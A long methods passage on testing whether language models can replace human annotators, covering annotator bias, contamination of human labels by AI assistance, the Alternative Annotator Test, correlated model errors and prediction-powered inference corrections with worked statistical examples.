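*Representation bias* comes from having the wrong picture of the group, and *processing bias* comes from turning that picture into a wrong judgment. For example, an older annotator guessing how Generation Z would react to the slang word "slay" may think of a few unrepresentative young relatives, and may also take the word to be violent when it is praise.

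If the two biases are *r* and *q*, the squared total bias is

(*r* + *q*)² = *r*² + *q*² + 2*rq*.

If two biases each lower an estimate by 10 points, it ends up 20 points too low, but if one lowers it by 10 points and the other raises it by 10, they cancel. Amin and colleagues suggest that a person's social identity tends to make the two biases push in the same direction, whereas in a model they come from different stages of training. Their results are consistent with this explanation, but they did not measure the two biases separately.

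Averaging more estimates does not remove a bias that the annotators share. A model's estimates vary little, so they compare well with a small number of human labels, but a large enough random sample of the group is more accurate because its average has no systematic bias.

The main test used 120 online comments. At least 50 people from each comment's target group had said whether they found it toxic, and models then estimated the percentage who would find it toxic. For women's judgments, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of labels from three to five women.

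That sounds more impressive than it is, because a few yes-or-no answers are a poor guide to a percentage. If 30% of women would call a comment toxic, the average of four women's answers is typically off by

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 4) ≈ 23 percentage points.

An equally accurate model could still be badly wrong about any one comment. It is a good substitute for a handful of crowd workers but not for a proper survey.

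The advantage has limits. On a second dataset, about the safety of chatbot conversations, the model's errors grew as the group became more specific and tended to be larger for less common groups. People were significantly better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Letting models reason first sometimes made their estimates worse, apparently because they began to apply a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how many people would object. Amin and colleagues warn against extending their results to moral or political judgments without new tests.

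These results seem to conflict with those of Russo and colleagues, who found that models reproduced divided opinion badly. The format of the questions may explain the difference, since Russo and colleagues collected many separate verdicts, whereas Amin and colleagues asked for a percentage. A model can correctly estimate that about half of a group would object to something and still give the same verdict every time it is asked for its own. Asking for the percentage is therefore more promising for divided questions, though the two studies also differ in subject.

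### Human labels shaped by models

All of these comparisons assume that the human labels came from people's own judgment, which is becoming harder to guarantee. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (404 Media, September 2026), Cox reported that contractors who rate and improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One contractor said this happened "all the time". The supplier Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

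Cox's evidence comes from internal documents and a few anonymous contractors, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. Employers can't easily measure it either. According to one document, people who check contractors' work should not use AI detection software because it is unreliable. If a fifth of the "human" labels in a reference sample were copied from the model under test, and the model matches 70% of genuine human labels, the measured agreement would be 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%.

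Contamination also happens openly, when a team shows people a model's suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured the effect in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, an experiment with 410 crowd workers. Groups of five labelled the themes in 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccines and the pandemic, and a theme counted if at least three of the five chose it. Only some groups saw GPT-4's suggestions.

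| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's F1, with the majority labels as the standard | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| Seconds per excerpt | 54 | 66–79 |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its apparent improvement came entirely from the change in the human standard. A report on residents' reasons for getting vaccinated would also have changed, because a motive that people rarely identified without AI suggestions became one of the most common. Telling the workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this. The suggestions didn't save time either, although workers spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

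Some of the suggestions may have corrected mistakes, since unaided crowd workers often disagreed. The experiment had no expert labels to show how many. But even if every change was an improvement, the assisted labels can't serve as an independent test of GPT-4.

The problem also arises in tasks that have a correct answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and Kreuter (2025) had people check supposedly AI-generated readings of emissions tables. People with a more favourable attitude to AI let more errors through. A team's reference sample may therefore depend on how much its annotators trust the technology they are checking.

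To guard against covert AI use by their crowd workers, Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, added a hidden field that only bots would fill in, and used several other bot checks. These measures make consulting a chatbot inconvenient, but they cannot stop a worker from photographing the screen.

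## Testing whether a model may replace human annotators

Once a team has decided whose judgment counts, it can test a model against that judgment. The order matters because people who have already seen the model's labels can easily adjust the codebook, the sample or their own opinions to match those labels.

Nakamura and colleagues advise applying the codebook by hand to a small random sample, clearing up the ambiguities this exposes, and only then checking candidate models. If the team changes a rule later, people have to relabel the affected items, because otherwise their labels and the model's will be based on different definitions.

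The team then draws the human reference sample at random from the collection it plans to analyse. Error rates measured on another collection may not apply, even with the same model and prompt. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20% of harmless posts that contain a swear word and 1% of other harmless posts. Its false alarm rate will be 2.9% on a forum where a tenth of the harmless posts contain swearing, and 10.5% on one where half do.

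Several people label the sample independently, without seeing the model's labels, because seeing them pulls people's answers towards the model's. The team then splits the sample in two. It can try as many prompts and models as it likes on one part, but should use the other only once, to test the final configuration. Suppose 20 configurations are all truly 85% accurate and the team tries each on the same 100 posts. If their errors were independent, the best would typically score about 92% by luck. Real configurations share many errors, so the boost would be smaller, but it would still disappear on new posts.

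Finally, the team reports the miss rate and false alarm rate for each category, and separately for each group the study will compare, because unequal error rates can make the groups appear to differ when they do not.

### How many human labels are enough

The precision of a miss rate depends on the number of true positives in the sample, however many other posts people have labelled. If there are *n* true positives and the miss rate is *m*, the 95% margin of error is about

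1.96 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*).

If a model misses 10% of a sample of 100 posts that are actually positive, the 95% margin of error is 5.9 percentage points, so the true miss rate could be from about 4% to 16%. Halving the margin takes four times as many positive posts. The table shows how many posts a team would have to draw at random to find them.

| Prevalence | Posts for 100 hateful ones (±6 points) | Posts for 400 hateful ones (±3 points) |
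|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 800 |
| 20% | 500 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 40,000 |

Comparing miss rates between groups requires a larger sample. With 100 hateful posts from each of two groups and miss rates near 10%, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If 5% of posts are hateful, finding those 200 hateful posts takes a sample of about 4,000.

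When a category is rare, the false alarm rate is much easier to measure than the miss rate. A random sample of 2,000 posts at 5% prevalence contains 1,900 harmless ones, enough to measure a 10% false alarm rate to within 1.4 points. Prevalence estimates also depend far more on the false alarm rate. By the formula for measured prevalence, an extra point of false alarms adds 0.95 points to the estimate, while an extra point of misses removes only 0.05. A team therefore needs a precise miss rate if it wants to study the hateful posts themselves, but not if it wants only the overall percentage.

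Researchers often reduce the number of human labels they need by oversampling likely positives. Suppose 5,000 of a collection's 100,000 posts are hateful, and a broad screen, such as a list of suspicious words combined with several models' flags, picks out 20,000 posts that include nearly all of them. People label 400 random posts from inside the screen, about 100 of them hateful, and 400 from outside it. This takes 800 labels, whereas a random sample of the whole collection would need about 2,000 to include 100 hateful posts.

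The team then has to reweight the results. Each labelled post from inside the screen stands for 50 posts in the collection, and each one from outside stands for 200. Say the annotator model wrongly flags 60 of the 300 harmless posts inside and 4 of the 400 outside. The raw false alarm rate is 64/700 = 9.1%, but the correct one is

(60 × 50 + 4 × 200) / (300 × 50 + 400 × 200) = 4.0%.

The raw figure is too high because the model also tends to wrongly flag harmless posts that look suspicious enough for the screen. Reweighting, however, makes the estimated miss rate sensitive to single errors outside the screen. If the model misses 10 of the 100 hateful posts inside the screen, its miss rate is 10%, but one missed hateful post among the 400 outside would raise the estimate to 13.5%. The screen should therefore be broad, and it should not be based on the annotator model's own flags, because every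 hateful post the model misses would then fall outside it.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

A team can't decide from an error rate alone whether a model is good enough to replace human annotators. An F1 of 0.6 might be poor on an easy task but better than most people manage on a hard one. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a yes-or-no test of whether the model represents a group of annotators as well as one of its own members does. The test needs at least three human annotators, and Calderon and colleagues suggest that 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

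Suppose three students, A, B and C, have each labelled the same 100 posts. The test leaves out A and checks whether A's label or the model's matches more of B's and C's labels on each post. Say they do equally well on 80 posts, A does better on 12 and the model does better on 8. Ties count for both, so the model does at least as well as A on 88% of posts, and A does at least as well as the model on 92%.

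The model is slightly worse but far cheaper, so the test allows for cost with a margin, ε. The model beats A if its percentage is significantly higher than A's percentage minus ε. As a rule of thumb, Calderon and colleagues set ε to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. With the margin for trained annotators, A's 92% becomes 77%, and a paired t-test gives a p value of about 0.008. With the margin for crowd workers, the p value would be about 0.09, and the model would not beat A.

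The test then leaves out B, and then C. Running three tests makes a win by chance more likely, so the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure sets a stricter threshold for each win, which keeps the expected share of wins that are false at or below 5%. With three annotators, a single win needs a p value below about 0.009, and two wins need both p values below about 0.018. If the three p values are 0.008, 0.015 and 0.2, the model beats two of the three students. This gives it a *winning rate* of 67%, which passes because it is at least 50%.

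Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024 or earlier. Two of the models could not process images, so only four were tested on the two tasks with images. The results given here are for prompts without examples.

| Task | Annotators | ε | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |
| Sentiment about food, service and so on | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 5 of 6 |
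| Framing of climate articles | Trained | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions in images | Trained | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Quality of prompts | Trained | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Relation between two words | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | Experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |
| Quality of summaries | Experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
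| Comparison of chatbot conversations | Experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |

Models passed in 14 of 22 attempts against crowd workers but only 2 of 18 against experts, even though the margin, ε, was wider for experts. The tasks also differed between the two groups. With four examples in the prompt, two models passed on summaries, which left the comparison of conversations as the only task that no model passed. Nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05, so a team should set ε before it sees the results.

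### How a biased model can pass

The test can't detect a bias that the model shares with the human annotators. If all three student annotators read hostility into any sentence that names the Freedom Party, a model that does the same will agree with them and pass, while a model that reads the sentences correctly will do worse.

The test can also miss a bias that affects only a small part of the sample. Suppose 5 of 100 posts are hateful, three crowd workers label every post correctly, and a model labels every post "not hateful". The model ties with each worker on 95 posts and loses on 5, so it does at least as well as the worker on 95% of posts, while the worker does at least as well as the model on 100%. With ε at 0.1, each p value is about 0.012, low enough to count as a win against all three workers after the correction. The model passes with a winning rate of 100% even though it missed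 every hateful post.

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In their data on summaries, experts had given 89% of the texts the top score for consistency, and a model that always gave the top score would have passed. They propose weighting each item by the rarity of its majority label, so that every category counts equally. The model that never flags anything would then fail.

Weighting by label doesn't help if the errors are concentrated on a group instead of a category. Suppose 10 of the 100 posts are about one party, and the model wrongly labels 5 of those as hostile but matches the workers everywhere else. It again loses on five posts and passes, although half of its labels for that party are wrong. Weighting could even make this worse, because the five posts belong to the more common category, "not hostile", and would count for less.

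The safeguard is to run the test separately for each group. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using a version of the test for projects where different people label different items. It repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human labels each, swaps one of the three for the model's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if the swap increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by reliably less than a tenth. If alpha is 0.60 with only human labels, for example, it has to stay above 0.56 after the swap.

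On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters. When they repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race, three of the four failed among Latinx raters. This doesn't prove bias, because a model can also fail when the data are too noisy, but it shows that a pooled result can conceal failure within a group. An uninformative model can also pass when people hardly agree, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where people's alpha is at least 0.2.

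Their results cover 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When prompted for reasoning, models passed in 71 of the 201 pairings of model and dataset (35%). Every model passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on a hate-speech dataset. The test worked well on one set of photographs for which the correct labels were known. None of the 36 combinations of model and prompt that were less accurate than people passed, while 8 of the other 9 did.

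If a pass with any of up to five prompting methods counts, the figure rises from 35% to 47%. But that gives each model several attempts on the same items, so some of the extra passes may be luck. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) applied the original test to German students' answers in economics and medicine. Models passed on 90 of 103 grading criteria, but the researchers had 523 prompt configurations and 15 models to choose from, so some of these passes may also be luck. A team that chooses its configuration by comparing results needs to run the final test on answers it did not use for that choice.

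### Letting models' disagreements guide the experts

Some cheaper methods use human labels only where models disagree. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tried this on transcripts of tutoring sessions, in which each utterance gets a label for the tutor's strategy. Two experts had spent six months refining the codebook in weekly meetings. The researchers went back to the earliest version, had six models apply it to 6,595 new utterances, and scored the disagreement on each one as

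−Σ *p* log₂ *p* / log₂ 6,

where *p* is the share of models that chose a given label. The score is 0 if all six agree, 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if they choose six different labels.

The team then compared ways for experts to resolve the disputed cases. In the most successful one, experts labelled the cases and explained their reasons, and a model used their answers to rewrite the codebook. With this codebook, models matched the experts' labels on 64.9% of test utterances. Agreement was 60.5% when experts instead answered general questions about the disputes, and 57.8% with the codebook from the six months of meetings. The new method took the experts only a few extra hours.

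This is good evidence that reviewing disputed cases is a productive use of experts' time, but the comparison has weaknesses. The experts already knew the task, and those on a new project might not. A codebook written by a model may also suit other models better than one that people wrote for their own use. Even with the best codebook, about a third of the labels were wrong, so the method can improve a codebook before validation but can't replace validation.

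### Why agreement between models proves little

The method cannot catch a mistake that every model makes, because the post never reaches an expert. For example, in *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) told ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to answer "No" if unsure whether a Bengali social media comment was hateful or sarcastic. Compared with a reference that people had helped to calibrate, the models missed 79% of the hateful comments and 75% of the sarcastic ones.

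The models agreed with one another most of the time, but only because their answer was nearly always "No". Chance-corrected agreement on sarcasm was about zero, so kappa would have revealed the problem here. It would not have revealed the errors if the models had all wrongly marked the same comments as sarcastic.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that a label is correct when the models tend to make the same errors. If two models are each 85% accurate on a yes-or-no label and their errors are independent, both are right on 72.3% of posts and both wrong on 2.3%, so a label they agree on is correct 97% of the time. But Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.56 between the errors of three frontier models. With that correlation, both models would be right on 79.4% of posts and both wrong on 9.4%, so a label they agree on would be correct 89% of the time, only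 four points more often than a single model's label.

Some pairs of models make even more similar errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the exam questions that both got wrong, which their shared ancestry explains. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

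Larger panels have the same problem. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to a test of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 questions that every model got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options, so if the models had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six more 36 of them did. A few of these "errors" might be mistakes in the answer key, so when a unanimous panel contradicts the human label, someone has to reread the item to tell which is right.

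These models are old and were tested on exam questions rather than annotation, but whichever models are used, people should also read a random sample of the posts on which the models agree. If they read 100 and find no errors, the true error rate among such posts could still be as high as 3%.

### Opposite slants and confidence scores

Models that err in opposite directions are more useful together than models that err alike. Baumartz and colleagues cite a study by Weidmann and colleagues in which simply combining models did not remove their bias, but pairing two with opposing biases improved the results. Suppose one model flags attacks on the left 10 percentage points more often than matching attacks on the right, and another has an equal slant the other way. Averaging their percentages cancels the slants. If the second model's slant is only 4 points, the average still has a slant of 3 points.

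A team that combines models with opposing slants still needs validation data. It has to measure the slants on reversed pairs or human labels from its own data to know that they are opposite and about equal. Two models may also balance each other on party politics but lean the same way on religion.

A model's confidence in its labels can help decide which posts people should read first, but only after checking how well confidence predicts accuracy on the reference sample. If labels with a confidence above 90 are 95% correct and those below 70 are only 60% correct, people's time is better spent on the low-confidence labels. Confidence can't validate the codebook, since models in the toxicity study stayed about as confident when they had the wrong definition.

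### Rebuilding a text from its label

In the Federal Reserve working paper *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, Hansen (2026) proposes a test that uses no human labels. If a label captures something important about a text, a model given the label should be able to write similar texts.

Suppose a model labels a passage from a bank's annual report as "negative". The model then writes 100 passages with negative sentiment on the same general subject and of about the same length. A sentence encoder measures their average similarity to the original. To set a threshold, the researcher treats passages the model wrote for the label as if they were originals, and calculates the same average for each. The label fails if the real passage scores lower than 95% of these passages. In Hansen's example, the bank passage scored 0.623 against a threshold of 0.620, so the label narrowly passed.

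Two preliminary checks guard against a model that merely confirms its own answers. When the model labels passages it has written, it should choose the intended label at least 90% of the time, and passages written for different labels should be clearly distinguishable. These checks can expose a bad set of labels. On a five-point sentiment scale, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose "mostly negative" for only 5–7% of the passages it had written for that label.

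Hansen compared the test with human labels on sentences from financial news. Where the human annotators had all agreed, Claude's label passed the test for 82% of sentences and matched the human label for 92%. Where they had often disagreed, the figures were 68% and 65%. The totals are fairly close, but some labels passed one check and failed the other. When Claude chose "positive" and people had chosen "neutral", about half of Claude's labels passed the test. Hansen suggests that Claude sometimes identified a likely effect on share prices that people had missed. That is possible, but confirming it would require other evidence, such as how the prices moved.

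The test works less well for value bias. Suppose a model classifies all profanity as hate speech. When asked for hateful posts, it writes profane ones and then labels them hateful. These posts look quite different from its harmless ones, so both preliminary checks succeed. A real post that is profane but harmless will resemble the model's "hateful" posts, and the wrong label may well pass. Hansen recognises that matching errors in reading and writing would escape the test, but considers them very unlikely. They seem quite likely with value bias, because the same network does both.

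Researchers studying hate speech may also be unable to run the test because, as Hansen notes, a model can recognise hate speech correctly but refuse to write it.

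## Combining many model labels with a few human ones

Researchers can use a random reference sample both to test a model and to estimate the error in its total, which they can then subtract. This way, even labels from a poor model can contribute to an unbiased estimate.

### Subtracting the average error

Suppose a team wants to know what share of a collection is hateful. It codes "hateful" as 1 and "not hateful" as 0, runs the model on every post, and has people label a random sample. The corrected estimate is

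corrected share = average model label (all posts) − average of (model label − human label) (reference sample).

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, built a general method on this formula, which survey statisticians already knew as the difference estimator.

The second term counts each false alarm as 1, each miss as −1 and each correct label as 0. The average of these values is how much the model overstates the hateful share in the sample. Because people labelled a random sample, this is also, on average, how much the model overstates the share in the whole collection. Subtracting it therefore gives, on average, the share that people would have found if they had labelled everything.

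This argument holds even if the model is inaccurate. Suppose a model labeled every post hateful, giving an estimate of 100%, while people labeled 43% of the sample hateful. The average error would be 57 points, so the corrected estimate would be 43%, the same as the estimate from the human labels alone.

Suppose Mistral labels a very large collection of tweets with the error rates it had in Kotte's hate-speech task (*m* = 0.051 and *f* = 0.604), and people label a sample of 500. Mistral labels 75.2% of the collection as hate speech, although the true share is 43%. The sample should contain about 172 false alarms and 11 misses, so the average error is (172 − 11) / 500 = 32.2 points. Subtracting this from 75.2% gives a corrected estimate of 43.0%.

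The correction fails if the sample isn't random. Suppose the team had people check only tweets that Mistral had flagged. About 46% of those are false alarms, and the sample can't contain any misses, so the team would subtract 46 points and report 29%.

The human-labeled sample must also be new to the model. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) uses data on house prices to show that confidence intervals are too narrow when researchers reuse a model's training data for the correction. Researchers run a similar risk if they choose a prompt using the same posts they later use for the correction.

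### Giving the model less weight

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. The variance of the 500 differences between Mistral's labels and people's is the share of tweets with an error minus the square of the average error:

0.366 − 0.322² = 0.262.

The variance of the human labels is 0.43 × 0.57 = 0.245, so averaging the 500 human labels and ignoring Mistral's would give a slightly more precise estimate than the correction does.

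Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by adding a weight, λ. The tuned estimate is

average human label (sample) + λ × [average model label (all posts) − average model label (sample)].

The term in brackets compares the share of tweets Mistral flags as hateful in the sample with the share it flags in the whole collection. If Mistral flags 78% of the sample but 75% of the collection, the sample probably has a slightly higher share of hateful tweets than the collection, so the estimate should come down. Setting λ to 1 gives the basic correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the model's labels.

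For a very large collection, the best λ is the covariance of the model's and people's labels divided by the variance of the model's labels. For Mistral it is 0.45. The estimate's variance is a parabola in λ with its lowest point at that value, so ignoring Mistral (λ = 0) beat trusting it fully (λ = 1) because 0 is closer to 0.45 than 1 is.

An older method solves the measured-prevalence formula for *p*, giving (measured share − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*), and substitutes error rates estimated from the sample. For Mistral, this means dividing by 0.345, which nearly triples any error in the numerator. The method can be unstable. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) simulates samples of 20 human labels, which may include only three positive items, and the typical error in the rate estimated from those items is 30 points.

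| Estimate from 500 human labels | Variance per human label | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.245 | ±4.3 points |
| Basic correction | 0.262 | ±4.5 points |
| Tuned correction | 0.207 | ±4.0 points |
| Dividing by estimated error rates | 1.32 | ±10.1 points |

### What a human label is worth

The gain from tuning depends only on *r*, the correlation between the model's labels and people's. With a very large collection, *n* human labels combined with the model's are as informative as

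effective number = *n* / (1 − *r*²)

human labels alone. Mistral's *r* is 0.40, so 500 human labels count as about 593. With *r* = 0.9, they would count as about 2,600.

When 43% of posts are hateful, a model that misses 5% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others reaches *r* = 0.9. If only 5% of posts were hateful, the same error rates would make half of the model's flags false alarms. Its *r* would fall to 0.67, and 500 human labels would count as only about 900. A model that does very well on a balanced test set can therefore save far fewer human labels on a rare category.

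Estimating λ from a small sample adds some noise. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, tuning λ helps only if *r* exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.10 for 100 human labels and 0.24 for 20. This threshold is only a rough guide for yes-or-no labels, which aren't normally distributed, but most usable annotator models should exceed it with 100 human labels.

A team may be able to raise *r* without changing models by using the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no labels. A yes-or-no label treats a post with a 51% chance of being hateful the same as one with a 99% chance. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) compares probabilities with yes-or-no labels on news sentences, social media comments and protest events. For one hate-speech dataset, it uses human labels for 300 of the 2,974 comments. It concludes that probabilities improve the regression estimates.

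### Splitting a budget

A team with a fixed budget has to decide how many labels of each kind to buy. If *v* is the variance of the human labels and the model labels *T* posts, including the reference sample, the variance of the tuned estimate is

*v* × [(1 − *r*²)/*n* + *r*²/*T*].

Consider again a collection of 100,000 posts, 10% of them hateful, and a model that misses 20% of the hateful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Its *r* is 0.68. Three people's labels cost 37.5 cents a post and Sonnet's cost 0.22 cents. With $1,000, the team could do any of the following:

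| Plan | Posts labelled by people | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 2,667 | 2,667 |
| Sonnet on all 100,000 posts | 2,080 | about 3,800 |
| Sonnet on 30,000 random posts | 2,490 | about 4,330 |

Running the model on everything wastes money here, because beyond some point another human label does more good than another 170 model labels. The best number of model labels per human label is

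√[*r*²/(1 − *r*²) × (cost of a human label / cost of a model label)],

which is about 12 in this case. A team that wants monthly trends or comparisons between small groups needs more model labels than this, and with a model as cheap as Haiku it may as well label everything.

By the same algebra, using the model to label a very large collection is worthwhile only if it costs less than a fraction *r*² of the budget. Sonnet's $220 is 22% of the $1,000 budget, well below its *r*² of 46%. If its labels were as weak as Mistral's, the limit would be 16%, and the team should spend the whole budget on human labels.

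Estimating *r* requires some human labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a formula for the number of human labels needed to reach a target precision, using a value of *r*² from a pilot study. If the pilot overestimates *r*², a team will buy too few human labels. For example, a team that wants the equivalent of 1,000 human labels and estimates *r*² at 0.6 will buy 400. If *r*² is actually 0.46, those 400 will be equivalent to about 740.

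### Unequal sampling and group comparisons

Sometimes a team has good reason not to sample evenly, for instance because hateful posts are rare. *Design-based supervised learning*, which Egami and colleagues proposed in 2023, allows this as long as every post has a known chance of selection above zero. It replaces each label with a corrected one:

corrected label = *g* + (*R*/π) × (human label − *g*).

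Here *g* is a prediction of the human label, based on the model's label and other facts about the post. *R* is 1 if people labelled the post and 0 if they didn't, and π is the chance that they would label it. The researcher splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a formula fitted on the others, so that a post's own human label doesn't affect its prediction.

Suppose *g* is 0.3 for a certain kind of post and people label one in 50 of them. A post that nobody labelled keeps the value 0.3. The value of a labelled post becomes 0.3 + 50 × 0.7 = 35.3 if people found it hateful and 0.3 − 50 × 0.3 = −14.7 if they didn't. These values make no sense for a single post, but if 40% of such posts are really hateful, the corrected labels average 0.4, however wrong *g* was. The researcher can then use them in a regression like ordinary data.

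Corrections can also remove a false difference between groups. In the earlier example, the model's labels gave 31% for group A and 38% for group B, although the true share in both was 30%. With human labels for a random sample from each group, the basic correction subtracts 1 point from A and 8 from B. But with 500 human labels per group, the corrected gap of zero has a margin of error of 5 points, so the study could easily miss a real gap of 3 or 4 points.

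*Confidence-driven inference* is meant to narrow that margin by choosing more carefully which posts people label. The model outputs its confidence in each label, and a second program is trained on the human labels collected so far to predict where the model is wrong. Posts with a high predicted risk of error are then more likely to go to people. In the version that Baumann and colleagues tested, a tenth of the sampling is uniform, so every post has some chance of selection. The method then weights each post according to that chance and tunes how much the model's labels count toward the final estimate.

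*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024), which introduced the method, tested it on five quantities. With 1,000 human labels, the effective number was at least 1,250. The method needed about 250 to 750 human labels, depending on the quantity, to match 1,000 used alone. Combining human and model labels without the targeted sampling lowered the effective number in both politeness tasks, and targeting helps only if the model's stated confidence predicts its errors.

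### How the corrections perform in practice

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared design-based supervised learning with prediction-powered inference. They used four datasets, including product reviews and German tweets, and four annotators: DeepSeek V3, Phi-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much older BERT. For each dataset they ran a regression with expert labels for every text, then checked how close each method came to that result with expert labels for only some texts.

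On average, both methods had lower error than the same number of expert labels alone. Design-based supervised learning usually had the lowest error, but on a dataset about misinformation it did worse than both alternatives at every sample size. The researchers could not explain this, though they suspect the weights, which can make a few posts very influential. Agreement between the models and the experts did not predict the poor performance. Both methods were unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels, so the experiments started at 200.

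Baumann and colleagues reached a less favourable verdict when they tested 21 remedies for LLM hacking. They chose posts for human labelling at random, by lowest confidence, or by predicted error. They then used the human labels alone, mixed them with model labels, or mixed them and applied a correction. When they used model labels, they picked the model at random, always used GPT-4o, or used the model that did best on the human-labelled posts. This gave three remedies that used only human labels and 18 that also used model labels, which they tried with 25 to 1,000 human labels.

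Mixing in human labels without a correction barely helped, and 30% to 38% of the hypotheses with no true difference still produced a significant one. Confidence-driven inference lowered this rate to about the intended 5% with only 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it substantially. However, the corrections missed true differences more often than uncorrected mixing did, by up to 60 percentage points. Part of that gap arises because uncorrected mixing produces significant results too easily, which also leads it to detect more of the true differences.

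The least favorable result for the corrections is how well human labels worked alone. With 100 human labels, the false positive rate was about 10%. With 1,000, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used model labels. At that sample size, no correction had fewer false positives for the same number of missed differences, whatever the significance threshold.

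However, a study with only a hundred human labels avoids false positives partly because it detects very little. If the labels were split evenly between two groups with true rates of 33% and 53%, the study would detect the difference only about half the time. Baumann and colleagues also found that when a team can afford very few human labels, adding labels from a strong model can reduce the overall risk.

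In theory, a well-tuned correction should never do worse than human labels alone when the sample is large. But many of the hypotheses concerned rare categories, where 1,000 labels contain few positive cases. The models were also weaker than current ones, so *r* was probably low on the harder tasks. Halterman and Keith still recommend combining model and human labels. They imagine a researcher who spends two weeks on the codebook, a day labelling a random sample and $10 on a model, and compare this with the two years that a traditional project might take to get funding, write a codebook and finish the labelling.

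The disagreement matters less for a percentage than for a regression on a rare category. The large-sample theory is most trustworthy for a percentage estimated from several hundred human labels, and λ will shrink towards zero if the model is useless. For a regression, a team should also calculate the result from the human labels alone and compare the intervals, because the model's labels have helped only if the corrected interval is narrower.

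### Texts without a single correct label

All of these corrections assume that each text has one correct label. For texts where the codebook allows more than one answer, Nakamura and colleagues propose counting them all as "no" to get a lower bound and all as "yes" to get an upper bound.

In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 texts were clearly "yes" and 20 were ambiguous, so the bounds are 20% and 40%. The human estimate (30%) and the model's (40%) both fall within these bounds, and the method doesn't require choosing between them.

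Finding the ambiguous texts would ordinarily require reading the whole collection. Nakamura and colleagues instead run several models and treat disagreement between them as a provisional sign of ambiguity. They then correct this measure using human judgments of a random sample, much as prediction-powered inference corrects labels. Suppose the models disagree on 15% of the collection. In the random sample, people judge 20% of the texts ambiguous, but the models disagree on only 14%. The corrected share is 15% + (20% − 14%) = 21%. The human check is essential because the models may all choose the same answer to an ambiguous text.

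The people doing the check have to judge whether another label would be defensible, not which label they prefer. Nakamura and colleagues advise them to call a text ambiguous when in doubt, since wrongly calling a text ambiguous only widens the bounds, while missing an ambiguous one can make them too narrow. The basic version also assumes that all unambiguous texts are labeled correctly, though an extension relaxes this.

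The distance between the bounds equals the ambiguous share, so they quickly become uninformative as that share grows. If one group's bounds are 20% and 40% and another's are 30% and 50%, the second group could be anywhere from 10 points lower to 30 points higher. This range reflects the ambiguity accurately, but the team has good reason to revisit the codebook before paying for more labels.

### The reference annotators' values remain

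A correction moves the estimate towards how the reference annotators would have labelled the whole collection, so it replaces the model's slant with theirs. Suppose that 30% of the Freedom Party's statements are hostile to immigration under the codebook, and a model's labels give exactly that figure. The student annotators, who can see the party's name, label 40% of the statements hostile. The correction will treat the model's estimate as 10 points too low and raise it to 40%, even though it was correct. No formula could have detected the problem. A gap in the codebook has the same effect, as Halterman and Keith's simulated protests showed.

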